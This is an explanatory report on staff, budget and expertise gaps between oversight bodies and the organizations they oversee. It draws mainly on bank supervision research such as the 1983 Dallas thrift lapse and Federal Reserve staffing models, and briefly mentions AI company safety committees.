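# Staff, Budget and Expertise Gaps Between Oversight Bodies and the Organizations They Oversee

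## Oversight bodies, their resources, and how to compare them with what they oversee

An oversight body is a group that checks another organization and can report on it, correct it or stop it. Examples include company boards, bank examiners and government auditors. Nearly all oversight bodies are much smaller than the organizations they oversee, and this gap in staff, money, time and expertise is called resource asymmetry. Researchers have studied its consequences mainly in banking, securities markets, aviation and government. Some companies that build artificial intelligence now have oversight bodies, but these are new and have little record to study.

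Oversight is effective when it finds problems, gets them corrected or deters them. A body can hold many meetings and publish many reports without doing any of this, so the amount of activity is a poor measure of its effectiveness.

### Who oversees, and with what powers

A company's board of directors oversees its managers, and the board's audit committee oversees the accounts, the outside auditor and the internal controls. The eCFR's *Listing standards relating to audit committees*, the federal rule for companies listed on US stock exchanges, requires the committee's members to be independent directors, with a few exemptions. The committee hires, pays and supervises the outside auditor. It must give employees a way to complain anonymously about the accounts, and it may hire its own lawyers and advisers.

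Regulators are separate from the organizations they oversee and act under public law. *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016) describes the powers of bank supervisors at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. They give each bank a confidential rating and can privately direct it to fix a problem by a set date. A bank that is slow to comply may face a public order, a fine, or limits on its growth, dividends and mergers.

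An inspector general audits and investigates a government agency from inside it, and the law protects the inspector general's independence. The US federal government had 70 statutory inspectors general in July 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Inspectors General in the Federal Government* (2026). They can subpoena documents, hire their own staff and report to Congress as well as to the head of the agency. They mostly recommend changes, and the agency decides whether to make them.

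The newest kind of oversight body is the safety committee, a board committee or similar body that reviews an AI company's safety decisions. In September 2024 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, announced that its Safety and Security Committee would become an independent board committee and that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until safety concerns were addressed. Fortune (2025) quoted the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, as saying that it can "request delays of model releases". The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) wrote that the committee "supposedly" holds an effective right of approval, including the power to halt a release. A reader outside the company can't easily tell whether the committee can halt a release or only request a delay.

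### Staff, money, time and expertise

Legal powers are a poor guide to how closely an oversight body examines the organizations it oversees. *Public and private enforcement of securities laws* (Jackson and Roe, 2009) compares the staff numbers and budgets of securities regulators around the world with an index of their formal powers. France scored 0.77 on the index, more than a standard deviation above the average, but its regulator's budget was $28,900 per billion dollars of national income, about a third of the average. The Netherlands had slightly below-average formal powers and well above-average resources.

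In 2006, La Porta and co-authors used the formal index and concluded that public enforcement did almost nothing for the growth of stock markets. Jackson and Roe reran those regressions with staff and budgets added. Across four measures of market size, the resource variables were statistically significant in 14 of their 16 appearances and the formal index in 3 of its 12. Later studies have also contradicted the 2006 conclusion, as the CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Public Enforcement of Securities Laws Is Effective* (2024) recounts.

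Staff and money are the easiest resources for researchers to count, but oversight bodies also need time. A committee of four outside directors may have a generous budget and still meet only a few days a year. Under the US listing rule, the company must pay for whatever advisers its audit committee thinks necessary, so an overstretched audit committee is more likely to be short of its members' time than of money. Hirtle and colleagues measured bank supervision in examiners' hours, which reflect attention better than headcount does.

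Expertise, the ability to understand what one is looking at, is the hardest of the four to buy quickly. Hiring ten more accountants will not help a body judge whether a safety test of an AI model was any good. Inspectors general build expertise through their placement inside agencies, which the Congressional Research Service credits with letting their staff learn the programs in depth. A safety committee can instead recruit experts. When the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's committee in September 2026, he wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that one of his aims was "to help provide expertise".

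An oversight body's resources are of little use if it cannot get the information it needs. Economists distinguish formal authority, the legal right to decide, from real authority, which goes to whoever holds the information. US inspectors general already had a legal right to their agencies' records when Senator Charles Grassley accused the FBI and a handful of other agencies of having refused to comply since 2010, the Lincoln Daily News reported. The Justice Department held that its inspector general needed permission from the department's leaders to see certain records. Grassley objected that this undermined independence and wasted time, one of the four resources. Congress strengthened inspectors general's access by law in 2016. OpenAI's committee relies on the company's own leadership to brief it on the safety evaluations of major models.

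### From resources to deterrence

An oversight body's resources affect the organization it oversees through a series of steps, any of which can fail. Staff, money, time and expertise let the body examine some share of the organization's activity (coverage). Examination uncovers some of the problems (detection), and the organization fixes some of those (correction). Organizations that expect the same treatment may avoid the problems in the first place (deterrence). Studies of oversight disagree partly because they measure different steps.

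Coverage is the easiest measure to observe. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) examined 2,362 registered investment advisers in fiscal 2023, about 15 percent of the total, and expected to examine 14 percent in each of the next two years, according to Private Funds CFO's *SEC*. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2025) reported that in 2025 the SEC asked for significantly fewer staff and again predicted a significant decline in coverage.

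Detection is much harder to measure, because the detection rate is the number of problems found divided by the number that exist, which is unknown. A rise in findings may mean better examiners or worse conduct. A careful study therefore needs independent evidence of the true number of problems, such as a second inspection of the same sites or faults that come to light years later.

To measure correction, a study would track how many faults the organization fixed after the finding, and how fast. Official figures often cover only what the overseer found or recommended. Shuppy and Moller (2025), in *Fraud Watchdogs*, report that in fiscal 2024 the federal inspectors general received $3.9 billion, issued 2,042 reports and identified $71.1 billion in savings. Their coordinating council estimates a return of $18 per dollar, which matches the savings divided by the funding. But $52.7 billion of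 those savings came from audit recommendations, which an agency may or may not carry out. The return is nearer to $5 per dollar if one counts only the $18.4 billion in recoveries and receivables from investigations. Safety committees at AI companies disclose less. Kolter declined to tell Fortune whether his panel had ever halted or altered a release, citing confidentiality.

Deterrence shows up in the behaviour of organizations that nobody has examined yet. The standard reasoning, which Jackson and Roe also use, is that a firm obeys the rules when

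probability of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

The probability of being caught is coverage times detection. Suppose, for illustration, that a regulator examines 10 percent of firms a year and its examiners spot half of the violations at those firms. A violator then has a 5 percent chance of being caught that year, and the penalty must exceed twenty times the gain to deter the violation. Doubling coverage would halve the required penalty. In theory, a small body with severe penalties can therefore deter as well as a large one with mild penalties.

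A count of sanctions can mislead for the same reason. Few fines might mean that the regulator is weak, or that it is so strong that no firm dares to break the rules, which is one reason Jackson and Roe measured inputs. *Public enforcement of securities market rules* (Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann, 2014) measured resources and results separately. It used data on the SEC from shortly after the Second World War to 2010, and found that budget increases raised both the agency's activity and firms' compliance.

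### Ratios and coverage

Two simple measures allow comparisons between bodies of different sizes:

Oversight ratio = overseers' resources ÷ size of what they oversee

Coverage = activity examined in a period ÷ total activity in that period

The ratio of an oversight body's resources to what it oversees can use staff, budget or hours as its numerator. The denominator is harder to choose. Jackson and Roe scaled staff by population and found nearly 39 securities regulators per million people in Canada and slightly more than eight in Spain, which has a comparable economy. The financial centres of Hong Kong and Luxembourg ranked highest on both of their measures, partly because these small places host so much finance. For the SEC alone, possible denominators include 29,000 issuers of securities, 15,000 investment advisers and $100 trillion in capital markets, according to the campaign group Better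 Markets.

An invented example shows how much the choice of measure can change the comparison. An oversight office has 20 staff and a budget of $4 million. Each person has 1,500 working hours a year for reviews, and a proper review of one decision takes 30 hours, so the office completes 1,000 reviews a year. The office could oversee a grant agency with 2,000 employees, which spends $10 billion a year through 50,000 grants, or a shipyard with 20,000 employees, which spends $2 billion a year through 2,000 contracts.

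| | Grant agency | Shipyard |
|---|---|---|
| Overseers per 1,000 employees | 10 | 1 |
| Oversight budget per $1,000 of spending | $0.40 | $2.00 |
| Share of decisions reviewed | 2% | 50% |

The office looks ten times better staffed at the grant agency than at the shipyard relative to the number of employees it oversees. It looks five times better funded at the shipyard relative to spending, and the shipyard gets 25 times the coverage relative to the number of decisions. The right denominator depends on where harm could arise. Grants go wrong one at a time, so the number of employees is a poor measure for the agency. The number of contracts would be an equally poor measure for the shipyard if the danger there were unsafe work by its welders.

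Coverage can mean the share of decisions reviewed or the share of money. If the office reviews the 1,000 largest grants and these carry half of the agency's money, it covers 2 percent of the decisions and 50 percent of the dollars. Coverage also doesn't reflect how thorough each review is. If the office cut each review to 15 hours, its coverage would double, but its examiners might well miss more.

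The ratio of an oversight body's resources to the size of the organization it oversees should not stay constant as that organization grows. *The Economics of Bank Supervision* (2016), a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's blog, Liberty Street Economics, reports that Federal Reserve supervisors spend 62 percent more hours on a bank twice the size of an otherwise similar one. Hours per dollar of assets therefore fall by about a fifth with each doubling. The published version of this research, by economists at the New York Fed and a co-author from MIT, is *Resource Allocation in Bank Supervision* (Eisenbach, Lucca and Townsend, 2022). It found large economies of scale, so examining a bank of twice the size takes less than twice the work. The lower ratio is therefore not in itself evidence that large banks are neglected.

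### Why troubled organizations have more overseers

Overseers spend more time on troubled organizations. In the same data, a bank with a rating of 3, which signals moderate to significant concerns, received 66 percent more hours than a bank with the safest rating, 1. US rules also require more frequent examinations of riskier banks. A simple comparison will therefore find more trouble at heavily supervised banks than at lightly supervised ones.

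The distortion can be large enough to reverse the sign of the result. In a hypothetical example, 1 in 100 safe banks and 10 in 100 risky banks would fail over a decade without supervision. Supervisors spend nearly all their hours on the risky banks and cut failures there to 5 in 100. A researcher who compares only failure rates would find that heavily supervised banks failed five times as often as the rest, and might conclude that supervision causes failure, even though it halved failures among the risky banks.

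Reverse causation can also make oversight look more effective than it is. Jackson and Roe point out that a country with many shareholders has many voters who want protection, so a large stock market may lead to a well-funded regulator. They believe causation runs both ways, but they could not separate the two directions with their data. Their correlation is better evidence against dismissing public enforcement than for any particular budget.

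A natural experiment, an outside event that changes oversight for some organizations but not for similar ones, avoids this problem. For example, a regulator might close a field office to save rent. Nearby banks then get less attention for a reason unrelated to their own health. A researcher records how those banks fared before and after the closure, does the same for similar banks elsewhere, and subtracts one change from the other. This removes the effect of anything that hit both groups equally, such as a recession. The method fails if the regulator chose that office because nearby banks were already declining or recovering.

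The Federal Reserve divides the country into twelve districts, and each district's staff concentrate on its largest banks. A bank that ranks among the largest in one district might be mid-sized in another. According to a 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, a district's five largest banks receive 15 to 50 percent more supervisory hours than banks of similar size outside a top five. Hirtle and colleagues matched these top-five banks with similar banks in other districts and found that the top-five banks took less risk. They acknowledge that they could match banks only on observable traits, and that differences in local competition or in the quality of supervision might explain part of the gap.

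A randomized trial removes that worry because the regulator picks which organizations to inspect at random, so the inspected and uninspected groups are alike on average, even in traits nobody has measured. Trials tend to miss general deterrence, however. Organizations that aren't picked still know that inspectors exist and may behave better because of it, in which case the comparison understates the inspectorate's overall effect.

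### What one failure can tell

A bank collapse or an aircraft crash may not mean that the overseers were too few or too weak. In the New York Fed's model of bank supervision, a bank chooses a high or low level of risk, and supervisors decide whether to intervene based on an imperfect signal of that choice. Luck also affects the outcome, so a prudent bank with attentive supervisors can still fail, and a reckless bank that its supervisors misjudged can survive. The New York Fed economists conclude on Liberty Street Economics that it is "nearly impossible" to draw inferences from an individual event based on the bad outcome alone.

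Suppose half of all banks have adequate supervision and 2 in 100 of these fail, while the other half have inadequate supervision and 3 in 100 fail. Learning only that a bank failed should raise the probability that its supervision was inadequate from 50 percent to 60 percent. Learning only that it survived should lower that probability by about a quarter of a percentage point. A bank's survival is therefore even weaker evidence about its supervision than its failure, and slides from the New York Fed on the same model extend the warning to single good outcomes.

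Investigators can do better when they recover what the overseers knew, when they knew it and what they did about it, as well as the outcome. Statistical work has a different problem, which is that failures are rare, especially among the largest banks, which receive the most attention. Hirtle and colleagues therefore measured bad loans and swings in earnings. This gave them far more observations, but they had to assume that a bank with fewer bad loans and steadier earnings is also less likely to collapse.

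## What happened when bank supervisors were few

In September 1983 the Federal Home Loan Bank of Little Rock, which supervised savings institutions in five southern states, moved its head office to Dallas. Most of its supervisors resigned rather than move. For about two years hardly anyone supervised the district's savings institutions, while similar institutions elsewhere kept their supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche treated the move as a natural experiment in *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking* (2018), whose final version is *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (2021).

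### Two field agents for almost 500 institutions

Savings and loan associations, or thrifts, took in deposits and lent mainly to home buyers. In 1980 they held about a quarter of the assets of all US deposit-taking institutions and roughly half of the country's outstanding mortgages. A federal fund insured their deposits. Twelve regional Federal Home Loan Banks oversaw them, under a board in Washington.

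The system divided oversight between two groups. Examiners worked for the board in Washington and checked each thrift's books for breaches of the rules, but they had no authority to judge what its loans were worth or to demand corrections. Supervisors worked for the regional bank, visited the thrifts, judged the quality of their loans and managers, and pressed the thrifts' directors to fix problems. When the supervisors resigned, the district lost the people who could act on an examiner's findings.

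The move had nothing to do with the thrifts' health. Texas politicians had wanted the office since the 1950s, but Arkansas's members of Congress blocked them until those members lost influence. The official argument for Dallas was its airport. The Comptroller General, who runs Congress's audit agency, surveyed the district's thrifts and found that they neither clearly favoured nor opposed the move.

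Of the 48 people in the supervision division, 37 left, including the chief. Nearly all of the other eleven were clerical staff or junior assistants. The two remaining field agents split a district of 550,000 square miles, and each was responsible for almost 250 thrifts. Later in the decade, regulators considered three thrifts per supervisor the normal maximum. Hiring replacements was slow, partly because the White House budget office ordered staff reductions at the end of 1983, and the district needed an exemption to recruit more examiners.

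Fewer examiners left, but the move disrupted their work too. Examinations per thrift fell by 28 percent in the district while holding steady nationally. That figure understates the loss, because most of the remaining examinations lasted less than a day, when several days had been normal.

### Riskier loans and faster growth

Congress had loosened the rules for thrifts in 1980 and 1982, letting them lend far more on commercial property, lend to developers for land and construction, and invest in subsidiaries that did business the thrifts themselves could not. Most thrift managers had no experience in these markets, and the loans went bad much more often than home mortgages. Kandrac and Schlusche measured the three categories together as a share of each thrift's assets. They studied only the district's federally chartered thrifts, about 170 in all, because these faced the same rules in every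 state.

Their estimate subtracts the change in this share elsewhere from the change in the Dallas district, a method called difference in differences. Before the move, the risky share followed parallel trends in the district and the rest of the country. Afterwards it rose sharply in the district and barely changed elsewhere. From the end of 1983 to mid-1985, the average effect was about 5 percentage points, or 3.5 points after adjusting for local economic conditions and each thrift's finances. The gap widened to just over 7 points by the end of 1985.

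A rise of 7 points was dangerous because thrifts had little capital. By the mid-1980s their net worth, as regulators defined it, averaged about 3.5 percent of assets. If a typical thrift put an extra 7 percent of its assets into risky property and lost half of that money, it would have no net worth left.

The district's thrifts also grew 15 to 21 percent faster than thrifts elsewhere. Their reported capital ratios rose slightly, which made them look safer, but the increase came from items such as goodwill and deferred losses, which the accounting rules of the time let thrifts count as capital. Without these items, the district's capital ratios fell by about 1 percentage point relative to other thrifts.

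### Testing other explanations

Kandrac and Schlusche used several comparison groups to check whether their results depended on the choice of group. One consisted of all federally chartered thrifts in the other eleven districts. Another was the neighbouring Atlanta district, where risky loans started at 7.9 percent of assets, against 7.5 percent in the Dallas district. In the first version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche (2017), they also matched each of 167 thrifts in the Dallas district with a thrift elsewhere of similar age, size, loan mix, income and capital. All these groups gave similar results, although the Atlanta estimates were often slightly smaller.

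Oil could also explain the added risk, because Texas and Louisiana depended on it and its price was falling after the boom of the 1970s. The researchers therefore compared Arkansas with neighbouring Missouri, which belonged to another district, because neither state had much oil. Arkansas thrifts still took on more risk as soon as supervision lapsed. Dropping Texas from the sample barely changed the results. The effect was also the same for thrifts with high and low net worth, which is evidence against the idea that the district's thrifts were gambling because they were already in trouble.

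The most persuasive check was a placebo test on commercial banks, a group that should show no effect. These banks worked in the same towns and could make the same kinds of property loans, so a local property boom would have tempted them as well as the thrifts, but they answered to other supervisors. Kandrac and Schlusche matched each thrift in their sample, in every district, with the two most similar commercial banks and repeated the analysis. The commercial banks showed no effect, with point estimates about a thousandth the size of those for thrifts.

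In early 1986 the national board borrowed 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts and sent them in for six weeks. Examinations that year rose to more than three times the 1985 number, and many thrifts had their first full examination in two or three years. Enforcement actions rose by 76 percent, and staff sent over 500 criminal referrals to the Justice Department. Extra risk stopped growing when the borrowed staff arrived, even though they knew nothing about the local thrifts beforehand. This is weaker evidence than the earlier rise in risk, because oil prices collapsed in the same months and would have discouraged property lending anyway.

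### The failures and their cost

To estimate how many thrifts failed because of the lapse, Kandrac and Schlusche measured how much each kind of risk-taking raised a thrift's odds of failing between 1983 and 1990. They left out the Dallas district because its overstretched supervisors may have let insolvent thrifts stay open. They then applied the results to the extra risk that the district's thrifts had taken. The estimated odds of failure were 30 percent higher, which adds about 5 percentage points to the 26 percent failure rate elsewhere. That means roughly 24 extra failures and a cost to the insurance fund of about $5.4 billion, or more than $10 billion in 2018 dollars.

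Kandrac and Schlusche call this calculation naive, and it produces the least reliable number in the study. Twenty-four is 5 percent of almost 500 thrifts, so the calculation seems to include state-chartered thrifts, although the researchers measured the result only for federally chartered ones.

Failures in the district were also more expensive, costing the fund 30 to 48 cents more per dollar of a failed thrift's assets than failures elsewhere. One cause was worse loans, which buyers of failed thrifts refused to take over. The other was delay, since a year before they failed, the district's thrifts were about three times as likely as others to be below the minimum capital requirement. For these findings, the researchers could compare only places, not periods before and after. But commercial bank failures were not clearly more expensive in the district than elsewhere, which is evidence against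 the local economy as the cause.

Thrifts took more risk because few supervisors were watching them, and the shortage also delayed the closure of thrifts that were already insolvent. But the district lost nearly all its staff at once, along with their knowledge of the local thrifts, so its experience is a poor guide to the effect of losing a tenth of the staff.

### Extra attention for the largest banks in a district

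Hirtle and colleagues' comparison of top-ranked banks with similar banks in other districts works because the Federal Reserve's district borders have stayed the same since 1913 while the geography of the banking industry has changed. In December 2014, the largest bank holding company (a parent company of banks) in the New York district had $2.6 trillion in assets, while the largest in the St Louis district had $26 billion.

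The 2019 revision of their study defines the favoured group as each district's five largest banks plus any others with assets close to those of the fifth. These banks received more than twice the supervisory hours that their size, complexity, performance and rating predicted. In the researchers' 2016 post on Liberty Street Economics, the extra was 15 to 50 percent. For the same difference in risk, a larger difference in hours means that each extra hour achieved less.

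For each quarter from 1991 to 2014, the researchers used a bank's size, structure, loan mix and share of local deposits to estimate how likely it was to be among the largest in its district. They then paired each top bank with two banks in other districts that had nearly the same estimated likelihood but did not rank at the top. The sample excluded the country's giant banks because no other banks were similar enough to pair with them. The largest remaining bank had just under $100 billion in assets.

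Top banks had about a quarter fewer bad loans than their matches, and their earnings were about 40 percent less volatile. The difference was largest in downturns, when a bank failure does the most damage. The researchers estimate that 20 percent more supervisory hours were associated with 9 to 10 percent less volatility in earnings, about the same gain in safety as adding 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital. The result for bad loans is only marginally significant, and measures based on share prices showed effects in the same direction but with less certainty.

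Closer supervision did not seem to reduce these banks' business. Their return on assets was about the same as that of their matches, and their loans and assets grew slightly faster, but the difference was not significant. This is evidence against the common complaint that strict supervision makes banks less profitable, at least for banks of this size. Compliance does cost money, however. In separate work on the same kind of data, Eisenbach and colleagues found that extra supervision made high operating expenses more likely and several kinds of loss less likely.

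### A model of scarce hours

Eisenbach and colleagues study how supervisors divide limited hours among a wider range of banks. Their data include about 770 holding companies with at least $1 billion in assets, from 1998 to 2014. Companies with over $10 billion received an average of about 6,900 hours of supervision a year, and smaller ones received about 300.

The model begins with a bank's chance of distress in the following year:

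chance of distress = Φ((R − γ × S) ÷ σ)

Here R is how risky the bank is, S is how intensively supervisors watch it, γ is how much supervision helps, and σ is the typical size of unforeseeable shocks. Φ is the normal distribution function, which converts a number into a probability by giving the share of a bell curve that lies below it. For example, Φ(0) is 50 percent and Φ(−1.6) is about 5.5 percent.

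The intensity of supervision depends on the hours and on the size of the bank:

S = log(hours) − α × log(assets)

α is how fast hours must rise with a bank's size to keep the intensity constant. Because intensity depends on the logarithm of hours, going from 100 hours to 200 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. An extra hour therefore has the largest effect at a bank that receives few hours.

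Each district's supervisors have a fixed number of hours for the year, so spending an hour at one bank leaves one less for the others. They divide the hours to minimize the sum of all the banks' chances of distress, weighting each bank by how much its distress would matter to them. The division is best when moving an hour from any bank to any other would no longer reduce the sum. The amount by which one more hour would then reduce the sum measures how scarce hours are, and economists call it the shadow cost.

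Estimating γ from data is difficult because supervisors spend more time at banks that worry them, and some of their reasons never appear in the records a researcher can see. A plain regression of later distress on hours found no effect at all. The researchers needed differences in hours that had nothing to do with a bank's own hidden problems, and they used three:

- **The needs of neighbouring banks.** When other banks in a district grow or get into trouble, fewer hours remain for the rest. A regional recession could hurt all of them at once, so the researchers controlled for each bank's current rating.
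- **Rank within the district.** This is the pattern that Hirtle and colleagues found. Here the top banks received 86 percent more hours than others of similar size and rating.
- **The examination calendar.** Simple, well-rated banks with under $10 billion in assets need an examination only every second year, so they receive far fewer hours in the year after one. The Bank of Italy has gone further and chosen which smaller banks to inspect at random.

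A bank was counted as under "severe stress" if it failed or received one of the two worst supervisory ratings in the following year. This happened to 5.3 percent of banks in an average year. Using all three sources of variation, the researchers report that doubling a bank's supervisory hours lowers its probability of severe stress by 2.3 percentage points. Using one source at a time, they found reductions of 1.9, 5.9 and 3.0 points. The reduction was close to zero at the safest banks and about 8 points at the worst-rated.

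The word "doubling" is loose here. The estimate is for one unit of the natural logarithm of hours, and one unit means multiplying hours by about 2.7. Putting the researchers' estimate of γ, 0.252, into their formula gives smaller numbers for a true doubling:

| Chance of severe stress before | After doubling the hours | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14% | 0.08% | 0.06 points |
| 5.3% | 3.7% | 1.6 points |
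| 50% | 43% | 7 points |

A cut from 5.3 to 3.7 percent is still a reduction of almost a third. The table also shows why supervision matters so much more at risky banks. The same shift along the bell curve changes the probability much more near the middle than in the tail, where safe banks are.

Supervisors assign the ratings that help define severe stress, which could bias the results. The study would overstate the benefit of supervision if extra hours made supervisors more lenient, and understate it if extra hours uncovered more problems. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with low return on assets, which comes from the banks' accounts, and found a reduction of 2 percentage points from a base of about 10 percent. They also estimated that doubling the hours cuts the chance of outright failure by about 1 percentage point. That is twice the average failure rate of 0.5 percent,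 and the chance of failure cannot fall below zero, so the estimate is useful only for small changes in hours.

### Why a constant ratio is the wrong target

The researchers' estimates of α were 0.52 for severe stress, 0.60 for failure and 0.76 for low returns. All three are below 1, which means economies of scale in oversight. With an α of 0.6, keeping the chance of distress constant at a bank ten times larger takes

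10^0.6 ≈ 4 times the hours.

| Size of bank | Hours needed | Hours per dollar of assets |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 16 | 0.16 |

An oversight body that kept its hours per dollar constant would divide its time badly. A ratio that suited a small bank would give a bank ten times larger two and a half times the hours it needed for the same chance of distress, while a ratio that suited the large bank would give the small one only 40 percent of what it needed. Estimates vary widely, though. An α of 0.52 implies that a bank ten times larger needs 3.3 times the hours, and an α of 0.76 implies almost 6 times.

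The same arithmetic applies to proposals to break up large banks, since two banks of half the size would together need about 32 percent more supervision than the original. The large bank may need less supervision partly because its loans are more varied, which may make it safer. The researchers show that they cannot use their data to separate this effect from an advantage in supervising large banks, although supervisory hours per dollar can fall with size in either case.

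Supervisors did not spend their hours this way. In 2016 the researchers estimated that supervisors spent 62 percent more hours on a bank twice the size. They later raised that estimate to about 94 percent, which means hours rose nearly in proportion to assets. Part of this rise was a jump in hours at $10 billion in assets, and that jump became larger after the 2008 financial crisis.

Eisenbach and colleagues explain the difference between the hours that banks needed and the hours they received by how much supervisors cared about each bank. A large bank's collapse can hurt its lenders, its borrowers and other banks, so supervisors gave it extra weight. In the model, the percentage rise in hours for each 1 percent rise in size is an average of two numbers:

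response of hours to size = π × α + (1 − π) × α̃

Here α̃ is how fast the supervisors' concern grows with size, and π is a share between 0 and 1. For severe stress, α was 0.52 and α̃ was 1.18. With π at about one third, the formula gives 0.96, which matches the response in the data. Larger banks took fewer resources per dollar to supervise, but supervisors' concern grew more than proportionally with size, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

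The researchers inferred this concern from how supervisors spent their time, so their estimate can't show whether the concern was justified. That question became more pressing after 2008, when supervisory hours rose by about 90 percent at banks above $10 billion and fell by more than 20 percent at smaller ones. According to the model, undoing the shift would have lowered the average bank's chance of severe stress by 0.9 percentage points but raised it by 0.1 points at the large banks. Weighted by assets, the overall effect would have been almost zero. Whether the shift was worthwhile depends on how much worse it is for a large bank to fail than a small one.

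Supervisors also spent less time on risky banks than the model recommended. Banks with the two worst ratings received over three times as many hours as banks with the best, but they would have received still more if supervisors had given equal weight to every bank's chance of distress. The researchers estimate that favoring safe banks in this way weakened the response to risk by about 30 percent.

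### Staff who arrive after the risk

A fixed total of supervisory hours becomes a serious problem when the organizations being overseen change faster than the staff can. During the financial crisis the Federal Reserve gained new institutions to supervise, including Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, just as the condition of its existing banks was worsening. By 2010 almost a third of its banks had ratings of 3 or worse. Its supervisory staff grew by roughly half after the crisis, but only gradually. Eisenbach and colleagues estimate that the shadow cost of a supervisory hour rose by over 50 percent between 2006 and 2009, stayed there until 2011, and did not return to its old level until 2014.

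If the supervisors had entered 2007 with their 2014 staffing, the chance of distress in the model would have been about 10 percent lower over the following years, with the largest effects in 2007 and 2008. The reduction is relative, so a 10 percent chance would become 9 percent. By this estimate, even a fully staffed Federal Reserve would have prevented only a small part of the damage.

The simulation also makes assumptions that favor early hiring. It assumes that the additional staff would have been as effective as the 2014 staff, although new examiners need time to train. It also assumes that someone would have paid for them before the crisis, when the need was not yet visible. The Dallas district had a similar lag for a different reason, since its supervisors left in 1983 and reinforcements came in 1986. Silicon Valley Bank also grew very fast before it collapsed in 2023.

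Eisenbach and colleagues roughly calculate whether more staff would pay for themselves. Raising the Federal Reserve's supervision budget by 1 percent would have cost $16 million in 2017, or $47 million if two other banking agencies had also expanded by 1 percent. They put the benefit at $270 million a year in avoided bankruptcy costs, which they estimated by applying the 0.012 percentage point fall in the average bank's chance of failure to all $19 trillion of bank assets.

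The estimated benefit is probably far too high, because most banks are small and most assets belong to large banks, which almost never fail. In the study, the average chance of failure is 0.53 percent when every bank counts equally and 0.08 percent when banks are weighted by assets. If the effect of extra hours shrinks in the same proportion, the benefit falls to about $40 million, which is still more than the Federal Reserve's own cost but roughly equal to the cost for all three agencies.

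### How far the bank results travel

Other research has similar findings. A review on Liberty Street Economics covers studies that used changes in size thresholds, distance from supervisory offices and rank within a district. It reports that more intensively supervised banks had less volatile income. However, Kandrac and Schlusche note that a 2014 study by Agarwal and co-authors found no relationship between the number of examiners and how lenient regulators were.

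The thrift experiment took place in unusual conditions. Deposit insurance gave savers little reason to care how a thrift used their money, so supervisors were among the few people with a reason to watch. Owners with little capital at stake could keep the gains from a gamble and leave most of the losses to the insurance fund. An organization whose customers, lenders or insurers watch it closely may change less when its official overseers leave.

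The timing also mattered, because Congress had just given the thrifts new ways to take risks and their managers started using them within months. If the move had happened in 1973, when a thrift could do little except make home loans, the same loss of supervisors might have led to much smaller changes. The case is therefore most relevant to organizations that have recently gained new ways to take risks. Studies of Federal Reserve supervision find effects in the same direction in calmer conditions and at better-capitalized banks, but those banks always had some supervision, and the estimates are for modest changes in supervisory hours.

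Banks are also unusually easy to study because there are hundreds of them, they file detailed accounts every quarter, and their mistakes appear as bad loans within a few years. An oversight body that watches only one organization, or organizations that fail rarely and suddenly, could be just as short of staff and have no data that would reveal it.

### Cuts to US bank supervision since 2025

In late 2025 the Federal Reserve announced that it would cut the staff of its supervision and regulation division in Washington by about 30 percent by the end of 2026. Michelle Bowman, the vice chair for supervision, completed a reorganization of the unit in June 2026 (PYMNTS, *Fed Reshapes Bank Oversight Unit to Target Core Financial Risks*, 2026). In October she announced a further overhaul. The Federal Reserve is reorganizing its bank supervision into five regions, each under one regional leader, and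 plans to let banks grow larger before tougher standards apply (Berry, *Fed's Bowman unveils major overhaul of its bank supervision*, 2026).

The staffing studies cannot be used directly to forecast the effects of the current cuts. Hirtle and colleagues counted the hours of examiners at the twelve regional Reserve Banks but not those of the staff in Washington, whose division is the one that is shrinking. Losing policy staff may do less harm at individual banks than losing as many examiners, or the harm may take longer to appear.

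The regional plan resembles a change that Eisenbach and colleagues simulated. They pooled supervisors nationally so that hours were equally scarce in every district. This lowered the average bank's chance of severe stress by only 0.04 percentage points, or by 0.24 points when weighted by assets. In their simulation of earlier hiring, the chance fell by 0.78 points in the years the hiring affected. Sharing staff more evenly can make up for only a small part of a large staff cut.

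In September 2026 the banking agencies also made more community banks eligible for an examination every 18 months instead of every 12, according to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies reduce regulatory burden for community banks* (2026). The longer cycle is only for banks in good condition, where the model predicts that extra hours do little. The risk is that a bank's condition could worsen between examinations while its last rating is still good.

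Studies have not had time to measure whether these changes affect banks' risk. Bad loans take years to appear, and Kandrac and Schlusche had to follow thrifts until 1990 to count the failures that began with a move in 1983. The new regions may eventually help researchers, because some banks that ranked among the largest in a district will rank much lower in a region, for reasons unrelated to their health.

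## Backlogs: which cases an overloaded regulator drops

Bank examiners mostly visit on a schedule, but many other overseers work on cases that come to them, such as tips, complaints and companies' admissions that their accounts were wrong. An oversight body's backlog is the work it has received but not finished. When too many cases arrive, an office can let them wait, spend less effort on each one, or turn some away. Researchers have found signs of all three at the SEC, the US securities regulator.

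### Why delay rises sharply near full load

In the simplest model of a queue, the average time a case spends with an office, including both waiting and work, is

average time = 1 ÷ (capacity − arrivals)

Capacity is the number of cases the office could finish in a year if it always had work to do, and arrivals are the cases that come in each year. Suppose 90 cases arrive and the office can finish 100. A case then takes an average of a tenth of a year, or about 37 days. If the office loses staff and its capacity falls 5 percent, to 95, the average time doubles to a fifth of a year, or 73 days.

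| Capacity (90 cases arrive a year) | Average time | Average number of open cases |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 days | 9 |
| 95 | 73 days | 18 |
| 92 | 183 days | 45 |
| 91 | 365 days | 90 |
| Below 90 | Grows without limit | Grows without limit |

When an office takes an average of 37 days to finish a case, staff work on it for only about 4 of those days, and it waits for the rest. Cases arrive in bunches, so the office needs spare capacity to work through one bunch before the next arrives. If only 45 cases arrived each year, cutting capacity from 100 cases a year to 95 would raise the average time from 6.6 days to 7.3.

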